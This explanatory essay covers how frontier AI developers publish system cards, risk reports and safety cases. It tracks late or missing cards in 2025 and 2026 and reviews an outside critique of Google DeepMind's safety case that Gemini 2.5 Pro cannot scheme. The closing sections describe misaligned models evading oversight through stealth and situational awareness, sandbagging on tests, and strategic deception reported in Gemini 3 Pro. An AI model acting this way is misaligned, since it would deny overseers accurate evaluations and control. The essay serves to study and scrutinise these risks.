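# When AI Safety Documents Reach Outside Reviewers and the Public

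## The documents, their readers and the decisions they support

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models of their day, such as those that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI train and sell access to. Before one of these companies releases a model, its staff test it for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and write up the results. The company publishes some of this material on its website, shares some only with outside experts or a government, and keeps the rest internal. How well the documents work as a check on the company depends on who outside it reads them, which version they see, and whether they read it while the company can still change its decision.

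### Four kinds of document

Companies use the names loosely, and a single file can serve several purposes, but the documents carry quite different commitments.

| Document | Who writes it | Claim | Decision it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card (or model card) | The developer | What a model can do, how it did in safety tests, which safeguards surround it | Public release of that model |
| Evaluation report | The developer or an outside tester | The results of particular tests on a particular model | Any decision for which the tests matter, most often release |
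| Risk report | The developer, at intervals | How much risk all its models pose together, given its safeguards | Whether to go on developing and using models on present terms |
| Safety case | Usually the developer | That a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting | That use, inside the company or in public |

A system card describes a model and can include bad news about it. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, published with the model in March 2023, called the company's safeguards limited and "brittle in some cases", and OpenAI released the model anyway. The description and the decision are consistent, because a system card need not claim that the release is safe enough.

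*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system poses acceptable risk. It also lists the arguments that safety cases typically rely on. An inability argument is that the model lacks the dangerous ability. A control argument is that the model has the ability but safeguards would prevent the harm. An alignment argument is that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. A critical reader would question whether the tests behind an inability argument were too easy, whether someone could get round the safeguards in a control argument, and whether an alignment argument has enough evidence about how the model behaves when nobody is watching.

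The same evidence can appear in several documents. Before GPT-4's release, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, ran a preliminary test of whether the model could copy itself and gather resources on its own. A write-up of that test would be an evaluation report. OpenAI's system card included the conclusion that the model was "probably not yet capable" of doing so. The same finding could have served as a premise in a safety case, though OpenAI would have had to make "probably" and "not yet" more precise.

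A company writes a system card when a model is ready, whereas it writes risk reports on a schedule and covers all its models in each one, including any that the public cannot use. Anthropic publishes risk reports, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed a section of its February 2026 report.

### Decision points and readers

A company makes decisions about a model on at least four occasions: when it starts or continues training, when it lets its own staff use the model in their work (internal deployment), when it releases the model to the public, and when it later changes the model or its safeguards.

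Some of the dangers of an AI model begin before its public release. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that a thief can steal an unreleased model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and that people or misaligned AI agents inside the company can misuse the model. It recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, at a minimum. The gap between training and release can be long. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022 and came out in March 2023, so the public had no document about the model for about seven months after it was trained.

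Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* that users have often discovered a model's capabilities only after its release, through clever prompts or by connecting it to other software. A company can also change a model without changing its name, which leaves readers with a document about a slightly different model from the one they are using.

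These documents have four groups of readers. A company's staff and board read them to make decisions. Outside specialists read them or contribute to them: external reviewers criticise the company's documents, evaluators test its models or internal systems, and auditors check its conduct against a stated policy, standard or law. Governments read them to plan ahead, and sometimes to enforce rules. The public, including customers, journalists, investors and independent researchers, mostly reads what the company posts on its website.

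Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) argue in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* that no single report can satisfy all these groups, because investors need to know about a company's financial risks, governments about effects on society and the economy, and AI researchers about matters that bear on safety and security. They also want companies to publish on a regular, predictable schedule, so that readers have the information when they make decisions. Both come from corporate sustainability reporting, and Wallace works for the Partnership on AI, whose draft disclosure recommendations the article discusses. Their advice probably suits investors better than it suits someone reviewing a model. Companies release a model when it is ready, so a report published on a fixed schedule may arrive weeks too late. They also focus on the reader's own decision, such as whether to buy shares, but the company's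 decision matters at least as much with a safety document.

### Before, during and after the decision

Suppose a board meets on a Wednesday to decide whether to release a model that Friday. If an outside biologist had learned in the spring which tests the company was planning, she could have asked for harder ones or for more time to run them. If she first reads the draft system card on Monday, it is too late to redesign the tests, but she can still tell the board that the evidence doesn't support the conclusion, and the board can postpone the release, restrict access or demand another safeguard. If she first reads the card when it is published on Friday, she can publicly criticize the decision, but the company has already carried it out.

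"Disclosure at decision time" means that people outside the company have the document while the decision is still open or while the board is reviewing it.

In *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, Belfield (2025) proposes that companies give governments, and where possible the public, certain information before a large training run begins. This includes the expected dates, the computing power, the kind of data, the capability level the company expects, and which outside bodies will test the model and for how many weeks. The information is useful partly because it can be compared. Computing power, data and duration should roughly predict capability, so a mismatch would be a reason to ask questions, and after training anyone can check whether the promised testers got the promised time. Belfield responds to the complaint about paperwork by saying that companies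 already hold all this information. That seems right for dates and computing power, but less so for expected capability, which is a forecast, and he grants that training runs can produce surprises.

When outsiders read the documents while a decision is being made, the company usually sets the terms. Anderljung and colleagues argue that for outside scrutiny to be independent, a developer must give up some control over who the scrutinisers are and how they are paid, what they may investigate and by which methods, what they can access, and what happens to their findings. The last of these matters a great deal here, because a reviewer whose contract lets her report a serious flaw only to the team that wrote the document cannot warn the board. Reviewers also need enough time. The same researchers blame the Boeing 737 MAX crashes partly on a rushed certification process, and recommend at least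 six months of outside scrutiny or adversarial testing before a frontier model's release.

Reading a document after the model's release can still be useful. If a company serves the model over the internet, good criticism may push it to add safeguards, limit access or withdraw the model. The company cannot do the same once it has published the weights for anyone to download. Late readers can also influence future releases and laws.

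Outside experts were involved with GPT-4 well before OpenAI decided to release it, while the public got the system card with the product. Starting in August 2022, OpenAI recruited more than fifty experts to try to make early versions of the model misbehave, and their findings informed the safeguards. But testing a model doesn't necessarily give experts access to the company's written reasons for releasing it, even when their results support those reasons.

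### What companies leave out

Companies that remove passages from a document before sharing or publishing it usually appeal to one of four grounds.

- **Law.** Secrecy laws can forbid publication outright. Competition law concerns the route more than the content: as Belfield notes, rivals who pass each other sensitive commercial information in private may run into trouble, while giving the same information to the public or a government should raise no such concern.
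- **Trade secrets.** Training methods, costs and release dates are all worth something to a competitor.
- **Public safety.** A detailed account of how testers got dangerous help out of a model, or of where its security is weak, would be useful to an attacker.
- **Privacy.** Test data can contain information about real people, and reports can name staff or testers.

Outsiders have difficulty checking a company's reasons for withholding information. OpenAI left the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method out of its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), citing both "the competitive landscape" and the safety implications of such models. Readers cannot tell which reason applies to which omission. A single stated reason can also cover several motives. Companies often describe their training data as commercially sensitive, and Belfield records the allegation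 that openness would also reveal copyrighted material and give evidence to people suing them.

Since these reasons apply to some readers more than others, a common arrangement is to have two versions, a shorter one for the public and a full one for people the company trusts. Belfield gives the example of security. A company could state publicly that its protections meet its commitments, and tell its home government which of the five RAND security levels it operates at and what physical and staffing measures it has taken. The levels, from a US research institute, rate how well a developer guards its model weights.

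Public readers of a redacted document can't tell whether the missing passages would have changed its conclusion, but someone who has seen both versions can tell them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states at the top that no further redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. The public still has to trust METR's judgment about the redactions, but not that of the four companies.

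### From model cards to company frameworks

The practice of publishing a document with a model began with much smaller systems. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that released models come with a record of one to two pages. Most of its authors worked at Google, and they presented it at a conference in January 2019. They worried that people learned of errors, such as face recognition that failed on darker-skinned women, only once a system was in use. A card would report performance separately for different groups of people, along with the model's intended uses, its version and how it differed from earlier ones. The paper included example cards for a smile detector and a detector of toxic comments. The cards were meant for a wide readership, including software developers, policymakers and people whom a model might affect. The proposal also allowed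 for secrecy, since a developer need not "reveal proprietary training techniques" and might be unable to describe its training data in full.

OpenAI cited model cards and earlier system cards as inspiration for its GPT-4 card. It widened the subject from the model alone to the whole system, which includes usage policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse. The card compares an early version with minimal safeguards to the version OpenAI launched. The early version shows what the model could do if the safeguards failed, which is arguably what a reviewer most needs to know.

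Publishing reports became a shared commitment in July 2023, when several companies made voluntary promises to the US government. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they agreed to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope", which meant models more powerful overall than any then available. The reports were to cover safety evaluations, limitations that affect appropriate use, effects on society and the results of adversarial testing. Companies would include results on dangerous capabilities only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". The text sets no deadline, so a company that published its report a month after release would arguably have kept its promise. The commitment also did not cover models kept inside the company.

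Later that year, when fifteen companies had signed, Anderljung and colleagues went well beyond calling for published reports and argued that outsiders' findings should influence whether to train a model at all, whether and how to release it, and whether to restrict or recall it afterwards.

The second set of promises came in May 2024, when sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) announced them. In paragraph VII, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, the signatories promise to "provide public transparency on the implementation" of their risk management, except where this would "increase risk or divulge sensitive commercial information" out of proportion to the benefit for society. Even then,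 they "should still share more detailed information" with trusted actors, including their home governments. The commitments therefore provide for a public version and a more detailed one for trusted readers, but each company judges for itself whether the exception applies, and there is no deadline for sharing the detailed version.

The Seoul text covers earlier stages of a model's development than the White House text, since its signatories agreed to assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, expresses regret that the Seoul text contains nothing on internal deployment.

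The signatories also promised to publish safety frameworks, which are company policies on how to identify and handle severe risks, before a summit in France in early 2025. METR counted twelve such policies in its December 2025 comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Six of the original sixteen signatories, including IBM and Mistral, are not on its list. All twelve policies address accountability, nine address when or how often to run evaluations, and nine set conditions for halting a deployment. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its policy that METR read.

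Stelling and colleagues applied a stricter test to the same twelve companies' frameworks, scoring them against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would reach 54%, so demanding criteria can't entirely explain the low scores. The scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has promised. The wording is a bigger problem for outside readers. Most of the companies attach phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" to their most important steps, such as pausing development, and it is often unclear who has the final say. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may work better for a company's own risk management than for helping outsiders hold it to account. Some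 of the promises now have legal force, for instance in California.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026), the most recent comparison, covers conduct as well as written policy. Anthropic has the highest overall grade, partly for relatively strong transparency, and OpenAI leads on risk assessment, partly for the range of its work with outside testers. The three companies that failed were DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral, and the last two had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul.

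## System cards that came late or not at all, 2025 and 2026

The voluntary promises of 2023 and 2024 set no deadline for publishing a system card. In 2025 OpenAI, Google and xAI each released a model weeks before its card, and OpenAI released another without one. Some recent flagship models have had a card on the day of release. But companies still have wide discretion over which models need one, which explains several of the missing documents.

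### The releases of 2025

OpenAI launched Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes long reports, on 2 February 2025 and published its system card on 25 February. Google's delay with Gemini 2.5 Pro a month later was about as long but drew more criticism because Google was advertising the model as its most capable yet.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025. On 2 April a Google DeepMind spokesperson told *Fortune* that the company had tested the model before releasing it and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later Google still hadn't published one (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). Google published a six-page card by 17 April. It called it "inaccurate" to suggest that it had broken its commitments, described the model as a "preview", and said that a more detailed technical report would come with the final version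 (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*).

Kevin Bankston, who advises the Center for Democracy and Technology on AI governance, criticized the six-page card because it lacked important results, such as those of red-teaming, in which testers try to trick a model into giving dangerous help. He thought either Google hadn't finished its safety tests, or it had a new policy of holding back results until the model was available to every Google user. By July the card had grown to 17 pages, eight of them on severe risks such as weapons and cyberattacks, according to a comparison by the Future of Life Institute. Google eventually published much of what Bankston wanted, but the longer card doesn't show when Google ran the tests.

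OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 and said it would publish no safety report because the model was "not a frontier model". OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, did better than GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks, but the company was advertising GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, an older model. OpenAI's own tests had found some risks in GPT-4o, all below the level at which it would have considered the model unsafe to release. As Kahn and Nolan point out, nobody outside the company could tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that level. In the same week, OpenAI published a safety report of about 31 pages with o3 and o4-mini, so it was able to publish on time for a model it considered important.

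xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had a weaker record. The Future of Life Institute found no relevant card for Grok 3, and the post announcing that model reported no safety evaluations. Grok 4 came out on 9 July 2025, also without a card, and xAI published one on 20 August.

A card can also be published on time but contain little detail. Meta's card for Llama 4 had about a page on severe risks and no numerical results. Anthropic's card for the Claude 4 models was 122 pages long. Page counts are a crude measure, but it's hard to assess a test for biological weapons risk when the card leaves out both the test and the score.

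### How long the public waited

The table covers these releases and some later ones. A dash means that there is no lag to calculate.

| Model | Released | Safety document | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Research (OpenAI) | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro preview (Google) | 25 March 2025 | By 17 April 2025 | At most 23 |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April 2025 | None | – |
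| o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI) | 16 April 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 0 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 |
| Grok 4.1 (xAI) | 17 November 2025 | 17 November 2025 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 11 December 2025 | None of its own | – |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 5 March 2026 | None of its own | – |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 8 April 2026 | By 3 June 2026 | At most 56 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 9 June 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 0 |
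| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (OpenAI) | 17 November 2026 | 17 November 2026 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic) | 9 November 2026 | Date not established | – |
| Muse Ember (Meta) | 9 November 2026 | Date not established | – |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 18 November 2026 | Date not established | – |

Most of the November 2026 release dates come from TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup that took them from the companies' announcements and product pages. The date for Muse Ember comes from ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026). The Muse Spark report was certainly public by 3 June but may have come out much earlier, which would make the real lag much shorter.

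OpenAI's practice has clearly improved for its main models. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated the day its two models came out, and it includes a change log and a section on internal deployment. OpenAI has also begun to document smaller changes. In October 2026 it published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, a separate safety document for an update to two existing models, whereas in April 2025 it had declined to write one for a new model. California now requires large developers to publish a safety summary no later than deployment, which probably explains some of the change.

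It is harder to draw conclusions about the other companies. Anthropic published the card for Fable 5 on the day of release, but the table doesn't show whether it did the same in November. Without document dates for the newest Google and Meta models, we can't tell whether they came with cards. xAI has also released newer models than Grok 4.1.

There is also some evidence against general improvement. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* concludes that AI companies became less transparent over the past year, after scores on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 to 58 between 2023 and 2024. The index covers much more than when system cards are published, so a company's score can fall even if it publishes its cards sooner.

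### How a model can end up without a card

Google's main argument in April 2025 was that Gemini 2.5 Pro was a preview. But anyone could use the model, with some limits, through two Google products, and Google was making it widely available to American college students. That seems to me a public release in any ordinary sense, and the White House commitments applied to public releases. Google could fairly reply that previews change quickly, so a long report might describe a version that soon disappears. That is a reason to publish a short, dated card with the preview and update it later, rather than go three weeks without publishing anything.

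Google also said it would publish its fuller report "once per model family". Bankston worried that this would leave out versions Google had trained further for a special purpose, such as coding or cybersecurity. Such training can change a model's behaviour a lot, so tests of the original model may be a poor guide to the specialised one.

OpenAI's argument about GPT-4.1 depended on the word "frontier". The argument had some basis in the White House commitments, which covered only the most powerful models. But "frontier" compares a model with other models, while a threshold for dangerous capability is supposed to stay fixed. As the best models improve, a company could release a model that is well behind them but still past a danger threshold. A model that is weaker overall can also be stronger at one dangerous task.

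OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026 together with GPT-5.4 Thinking, but the system card covered only GPT-5.4 Thinking. Parv Mahajan and a co-author had come across the same gap with GPT-5.2 Pro. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026) describes how they spent $6,000 running LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks, on that model when they had meant to test GPT-5.2 Thinking. The Pro model did noticeably better, but they couldn't find any safety results from OpenAI to compare with theirs.

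They argue that GPT-5.4 Pro was probably the best system in the world at several tasks that matter for catastrophic risk. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, it scored 83.3%, against 77.1% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 68.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It also led on BrowseComp, which tests the ability to find obscure facts online. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, Gemini scored higher when neither model could use tools. The claim about dangerous tasks is an extrapolation from general benchmarks like these.

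After readers objected, the two corrected their post. The gap went back at least to o3-pro in 2025, when others complained about it. The Pro versions are also probably not separate models. A commenter had the impression that OpenAI runs the same underlying model on a problem several times and picks the best answer. On this view, OpenAI's safety tests of the underlying model should already allow for people building something similar themselves, so the Pro version needs no tests of its own.

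I find this argument reasonable, but it depends on how the tests are done. The results should carry over if OpenAI tests the underlying model with as much computing power as the Pro version uses, but if it uses less, they may understate the Pro version's abilities. OpenAI said in the GPT-5 system card that it had measured the Pro version's biological abilities separately because extra computing could raise the scores and the ordinary version was already near the "High" threshold. The important question for GPT-5.4 Pro is therefore how close GPT-5.4 Thinking was to the next threshold.

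Mahajan and a co-author think it highly unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro poses a catastrophic risk, largely because OpenAI's filters for dangerous requests also protect the Pro version. They would bet that OpenAI tested it less thoroughly than the ordinary version, but they have no inside knowledge, and OpenAI may have run tests that it didn't publish. They propose that a team of one to three people at an existing organisation run a standard set of safety tests on every major model released without a substantive card. This would provide some of the missing safety information within days, but only after release, and the team could only test the model with its public safeguards on.

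Many products built on AI models also lack system cards. The AI Agent Index examined thirty leading agents and found that the developers of only four publish a system card for the agent itself, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. An agent that can browse, buy things or run code may pose risks that a card for the underlying model doesn't cover.

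Limited releases make it harder to say when a system card is due. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers in November 2026 and planned to add more over the following weeks, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon with restricted access and later opened it to the public. A company that counts from general availability can say its card was on time even if selected customers have already used the model for weeks. Companies have good safety reasons to release a dangerous model slowly, but vetted customers are arguably the people who most need to know its limits.

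### What the Summer 2026 index measured

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index has no indicator for late publication. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. A system card published six weeks after its model would count as evidence in the same way as one published on release day, as long as it was public by 3 June.

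The contents of system cards mostly affect the grades for risk assessment. The institute recorded which dangers each company had tested for, how hard the company had tried to bring out the model's full abilities, whether outsiders had tested the model before release, and whether the company had released the same version it tested. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D−. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

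Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta released the same version that went through their final safety tests. Google changed Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final tests but described the changes in its documentation. xAI's card for Grok 4.1 included tests on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, but no risk level and nothing on whether the model could automate AI research. The institute found no mention of tests for biological or chemical risk for the flagship models of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral. These omissions are more serious than a three-week delay, though they get less news coverage.

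One indicator is whether a company had hired independent experts to check its own safety tests and its interpretation of the results. The institute found no mention of this for any of the nine flagship models. Outside testing was more common, but testers who run their own experiments don't necessarily check the company's.

Anthropic got a B+ for information sharing, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B−, Meta a D+, and the other five companies a D or D−. These grades are only loosely related to whether system cards came late. A company could publish every card on time and still get a low grade, because the ten indicators include whether it publishes the standing instructions it gives its models, whether it has signed various international commitments, how it reports serious incidents, and whether it answered the institute's survey.

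There are other reasons for caution. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the grades rest largely on public material, that four of the nine companies did not answer the survey, and that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk. The institute says it can't verify company claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. It also looked at only one flagship model per company, so it could easily miss a variant without its own card, such as GPT-5.4 Pro.

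### If the tests were finished on time

If Google's account of Gemini 2.5 Pro is correct, its staff had completed every important test before 25 March, so the people who approved the release would have known about the risks. Publishing documents late is much less serious than testing late, and critics sometimes confuse the two.

Still, for three weeks outsiders had only a spokesperson's word that the tests had happened, and no results to examine. Even the eventual card couldn't prove that the tests came before release, since a company can run a test after release and include it in a card published later. Publishing the card on the day of release rules this out.

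The delay also left outsiders unable to tell what Google's decision-makers had read before approving the release. They may have had a full write-up, in which case Google could have removed the sensitive passages and published the rest with the model. Without one, they approved the release with less information than the public eventually got. Or perhaps they had detailed results in a form unsuitable for publication, as often happens in large organisations.

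Late cards also create a more practical problem for customers. A hospital or software company choosing a model in the first weeks after its release would want to know the model's weaknesses before building on it, but some will have already committed to the model by the time a late card appears. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Nolan and Kahn that nobody would accept rushing a car or a plane to market and looking into its safety afterwards. The comparison is a little unfair to Google if it really had finished its tests, but regulators and buyers of aircraft don't have to take the manufacturer's word that the tests are finished.

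Publishing a system card on release day isn't a very high standard, since the company has already decided to release the model by then. The clearest case of earlier disclosure among these companies is GPT-6 Astra. In August 2026, OpenAI warned that the model might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model had reached that level and described the safeguards the company would use. OpenAI began the rollout on 3 September. Outsiders had almost four weeks' notice of the possible danger, but OpenAI announced its conclusion only two days before the first release.

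## An outside review of Google DeepMind's published safety case

In May 2025, a few weeks after Google's first short card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case covering the same model. It concerns scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developer didn't intend. The case appeared in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, a research paper that also introduced the tests the case relies on. Nearly a year later, six outsiders reviewed the case using little more than what Google had published.

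### Why the model was supposed to be safe

The safety case's main claim is that Gemini 2.5 Pro "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", meaning even if it had goals its developer didn't intend. It argues that a misaligned model would need both stealth (the ability to get round basic oversight) and situational awareness (the ability to work out and use details of the setting it runs in) to cause severe harm, and that tests indicate Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't have enough of these abilities. Since the model would need both, showing that it lacks one is enough.

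This is an inability argument, so Google DeepMind doesn't have to prove that the model's goals are good, which is a harder problem. But it does have to say how much of each ability would be dangerous. The researchers set the danger threshold at "basic" situational awareness and at stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans. They reason that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over a company, so a model under similar oversight would have to be about as stealthy as those employees to do the same.

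For the second step they ran five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

### How the reviewers worked

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review that took six people about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months. Some of the reviewers had never worked on a safety case. Google DeepMind clarified the headline claim before they started and was able to comment on a draft near the end. METR had fuller access than these reviewers when it reviewed Anthropic's risk reports.

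The team used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety arguments that Bloomfield developed with John Rushby. The method is meant to counter confirmation bias by making people search for ways their own argument could fail and record what they find (*Assurance 2.0*, 2020). A case consists of claims about the system, evidence, and arguments that connect the evidence to the claims. A defeater is a specific reason a claim might not hold.

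The comparison with employees is a good example. The claim is that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm. Google DeepMind's diagram gives the evidence as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found no worked examples or case studies in the paper, only a short paragraph. The argument connecting the two was therefore little more than an analogy. A defeater would be any case in which somebody under ordinary oversight did cause severe harm, and the reviewers proposed two:

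- On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The reviewers put the losses at $2 billion or more in the UK alone.
- On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million.

Nobody at either company needed exceptional stealth. A harmful change went through a privileged channel, and the ordinary controls didn't stop it.

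*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that a safety team must refute a defeater if it is wrong, or change the argument or the system if it is right. The case is incomplete until the team has dismissed each defeater or accepted it as a remaining doubt. Barrett and colleagues list twenty defeaters for the scheming case, ten of which Google DeepMind had already pointed out. Google DeepMind said the case would still hold in the near future, but didn't estimate the remaining risks or explain why they were acceptable.

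### What was missing

The paper never defines "severe harm". Elsewhere, Google DeepMind has described it as harm "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers thought the company had to choose a threshold to claim that a model stayed below it. They used their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident, which they based on a New York law and a British government scale.

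Of the reviewers' two counterexamples, CrowdStrike meets their threshold, but Knight Capital's losses fall well short of it. Under Google DeepMind's description, arguably neither counts. Both were accidents, whereas the safety case is mainly about a model that acts covertly and on purpose. The reviewers can fairly answer that the headline claim isn't limited to scheming, and that they understood from Google DeepMind that the broad wording was intentional. One good counterexample is enough to refute a claim that something "cannot" happen, but the CrowdStrike example is much less damaging to a narrower claim about deliberate sabotage, which is probably the claim Google DeepMind should have made.

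It is also unclear what system the case covers. "AI model" could mean the language model alone, or the model together with its tools, memory, monitoring and human supervisors. The reviewers drew up their own description with eleven components, and by their account Google DeepMind's tests examined only one of them, the language model. According to the paper, the case applies to "internal deployment", which could mean use within Google DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom maintain Android, Chrome and Search. The level of confidence needed depends heavily on which is meant, because an error could affect a small research group or the software on billions of phones.

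The paper extends the case to "immediate successors" within four months, which gives it a time limit of sorts. But the reviewers called this limit informal because it isn't tied to anything measurable. They were particularly concerned that Google DeepMind would be trying during those months to make its models better at planning and at understanding their situation. These abilities make a model more useful but undermine the argument that it is safe. The reviewers wanted the company to say in advance what test result or behaviour would invalidate the case.

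The reviewers found the tests useful but limited. Gemini 2.5 Pro's failures gave moderate support to the claim that it lacked the abilities those tests measured, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked those abilities in real use. Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness measured essentially the same skill. Google DeepMind acknowledged the problem of sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test, but couldn't rule it out.

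The reviewers also argue that testing a model's behaviour can't be enough on its own. For systems that could cause severe harm, they write, engineers typically have to show that the chance of failure is around one in a billion, and no known method can show this just by observing a system's outputs. No AI company could currently meet this standard. The reviewers accept that the gaps they found reflect the state of the field rather than a failing specific to Google DeepMind.

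### Whether anyone used it to make a decision

The reviewers couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 or had meant it only as exploratory research. They had read the paper, the model card and the company's safety framework, and found conflicting evidence in them.

The June 2025 model card cites the safety case when reporting that the March version of the model hadn't reached an alert threshold, a warning level set below the point of serious danger, which suggests that the case had some role in the company's assessment. But the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* describes its misalignment thresholds as exploratory and "intended for illustration only", and gives no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. By that description, the framework didn't specify any result on these tests that would have blocked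 a release. The reviewers were also working from a later version of the framework. According to Google DeepMind, version 2.0 came out in February 2025 and version 3.0 in September, so version 2.0 was in force when Google released the model.

The dates don't settle the question either. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro more than a month before the paper appeared. The safety case is about internal deployment, so it best fits the earlier decision to let staff use the model. Google DeepMind may have had a draft in time for either decision, but outsiders saw the argument only after both had been made.

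Google (2026) says that a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases. If that forum approved Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind could have answered the reviewers' question in one sentence by stating whether the forum's members had read the safety case, and which version.

The answer would also affect how harshly to judge the document. Barrett and colleagues held it to the standard for a deployment decision. Its lack of a formal record of hazards and a numerical risk target is serious if the people approving the release relied on it. A research paper meant to show how one might argue that a model can't scheme would hardly need either. A customer who sees a safety case cited in a model card will probably assume that somebody relied on it.

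### Google DeepMind's side

The reviewers give Google DeepMind a lot of credit. Compared with most public justifications for deploying a frontier model, they say, its safety case is unusually explicit about the structure of its argument, its dependence on tests and some of its weaknesses. Google DeepMind also open-sourced the tests, and its researchers told readers to take the human scores used for comparison "with a pinch of salt" and called some of their thresholds "somewhat arbitrary". The reviewers worried that their criticism might discourage other developers from publishing safety cases at all, since a company that publishes less gives critics less to work with.

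Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report*, published in November 2025, repeats the argument that a model needs both stealth and situational awareness to cause severe harm. For Gemini 3 Pro, it gives results from a similar earlier version of the model, which passed three of eleven challenges on situational awareness and one of four on stealth. The report again sets no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. But when outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances", the company concluded that severe harm was very unlikely because the model wasn't capable enough of stealth and situational awareness.

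By November 2025, the argument was supporting a conclusion in an official risk assessment, whatever its status had been in the spring. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026), who work on Google DeepMind's safety team, confirm that these tests feed into its risk assessments and give the Gemini 3 Pro report as an example, but they don't discuss the review. The reviewers' objections, especially their doubts about the human comparison and about how far the test results carry over to real use, therefore apply to these risk assessments as well as to the paper about an old model.

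Outsiders had less to examine for a later model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Google reported gains over Gemini 3 Pro on its misalignment tests and said the model was still too inconsistent to reach the threshold, but gave no details. Anyone can run the open-source tests on the public model, but they can't compare their scores with Google's because Google hasn't published them.

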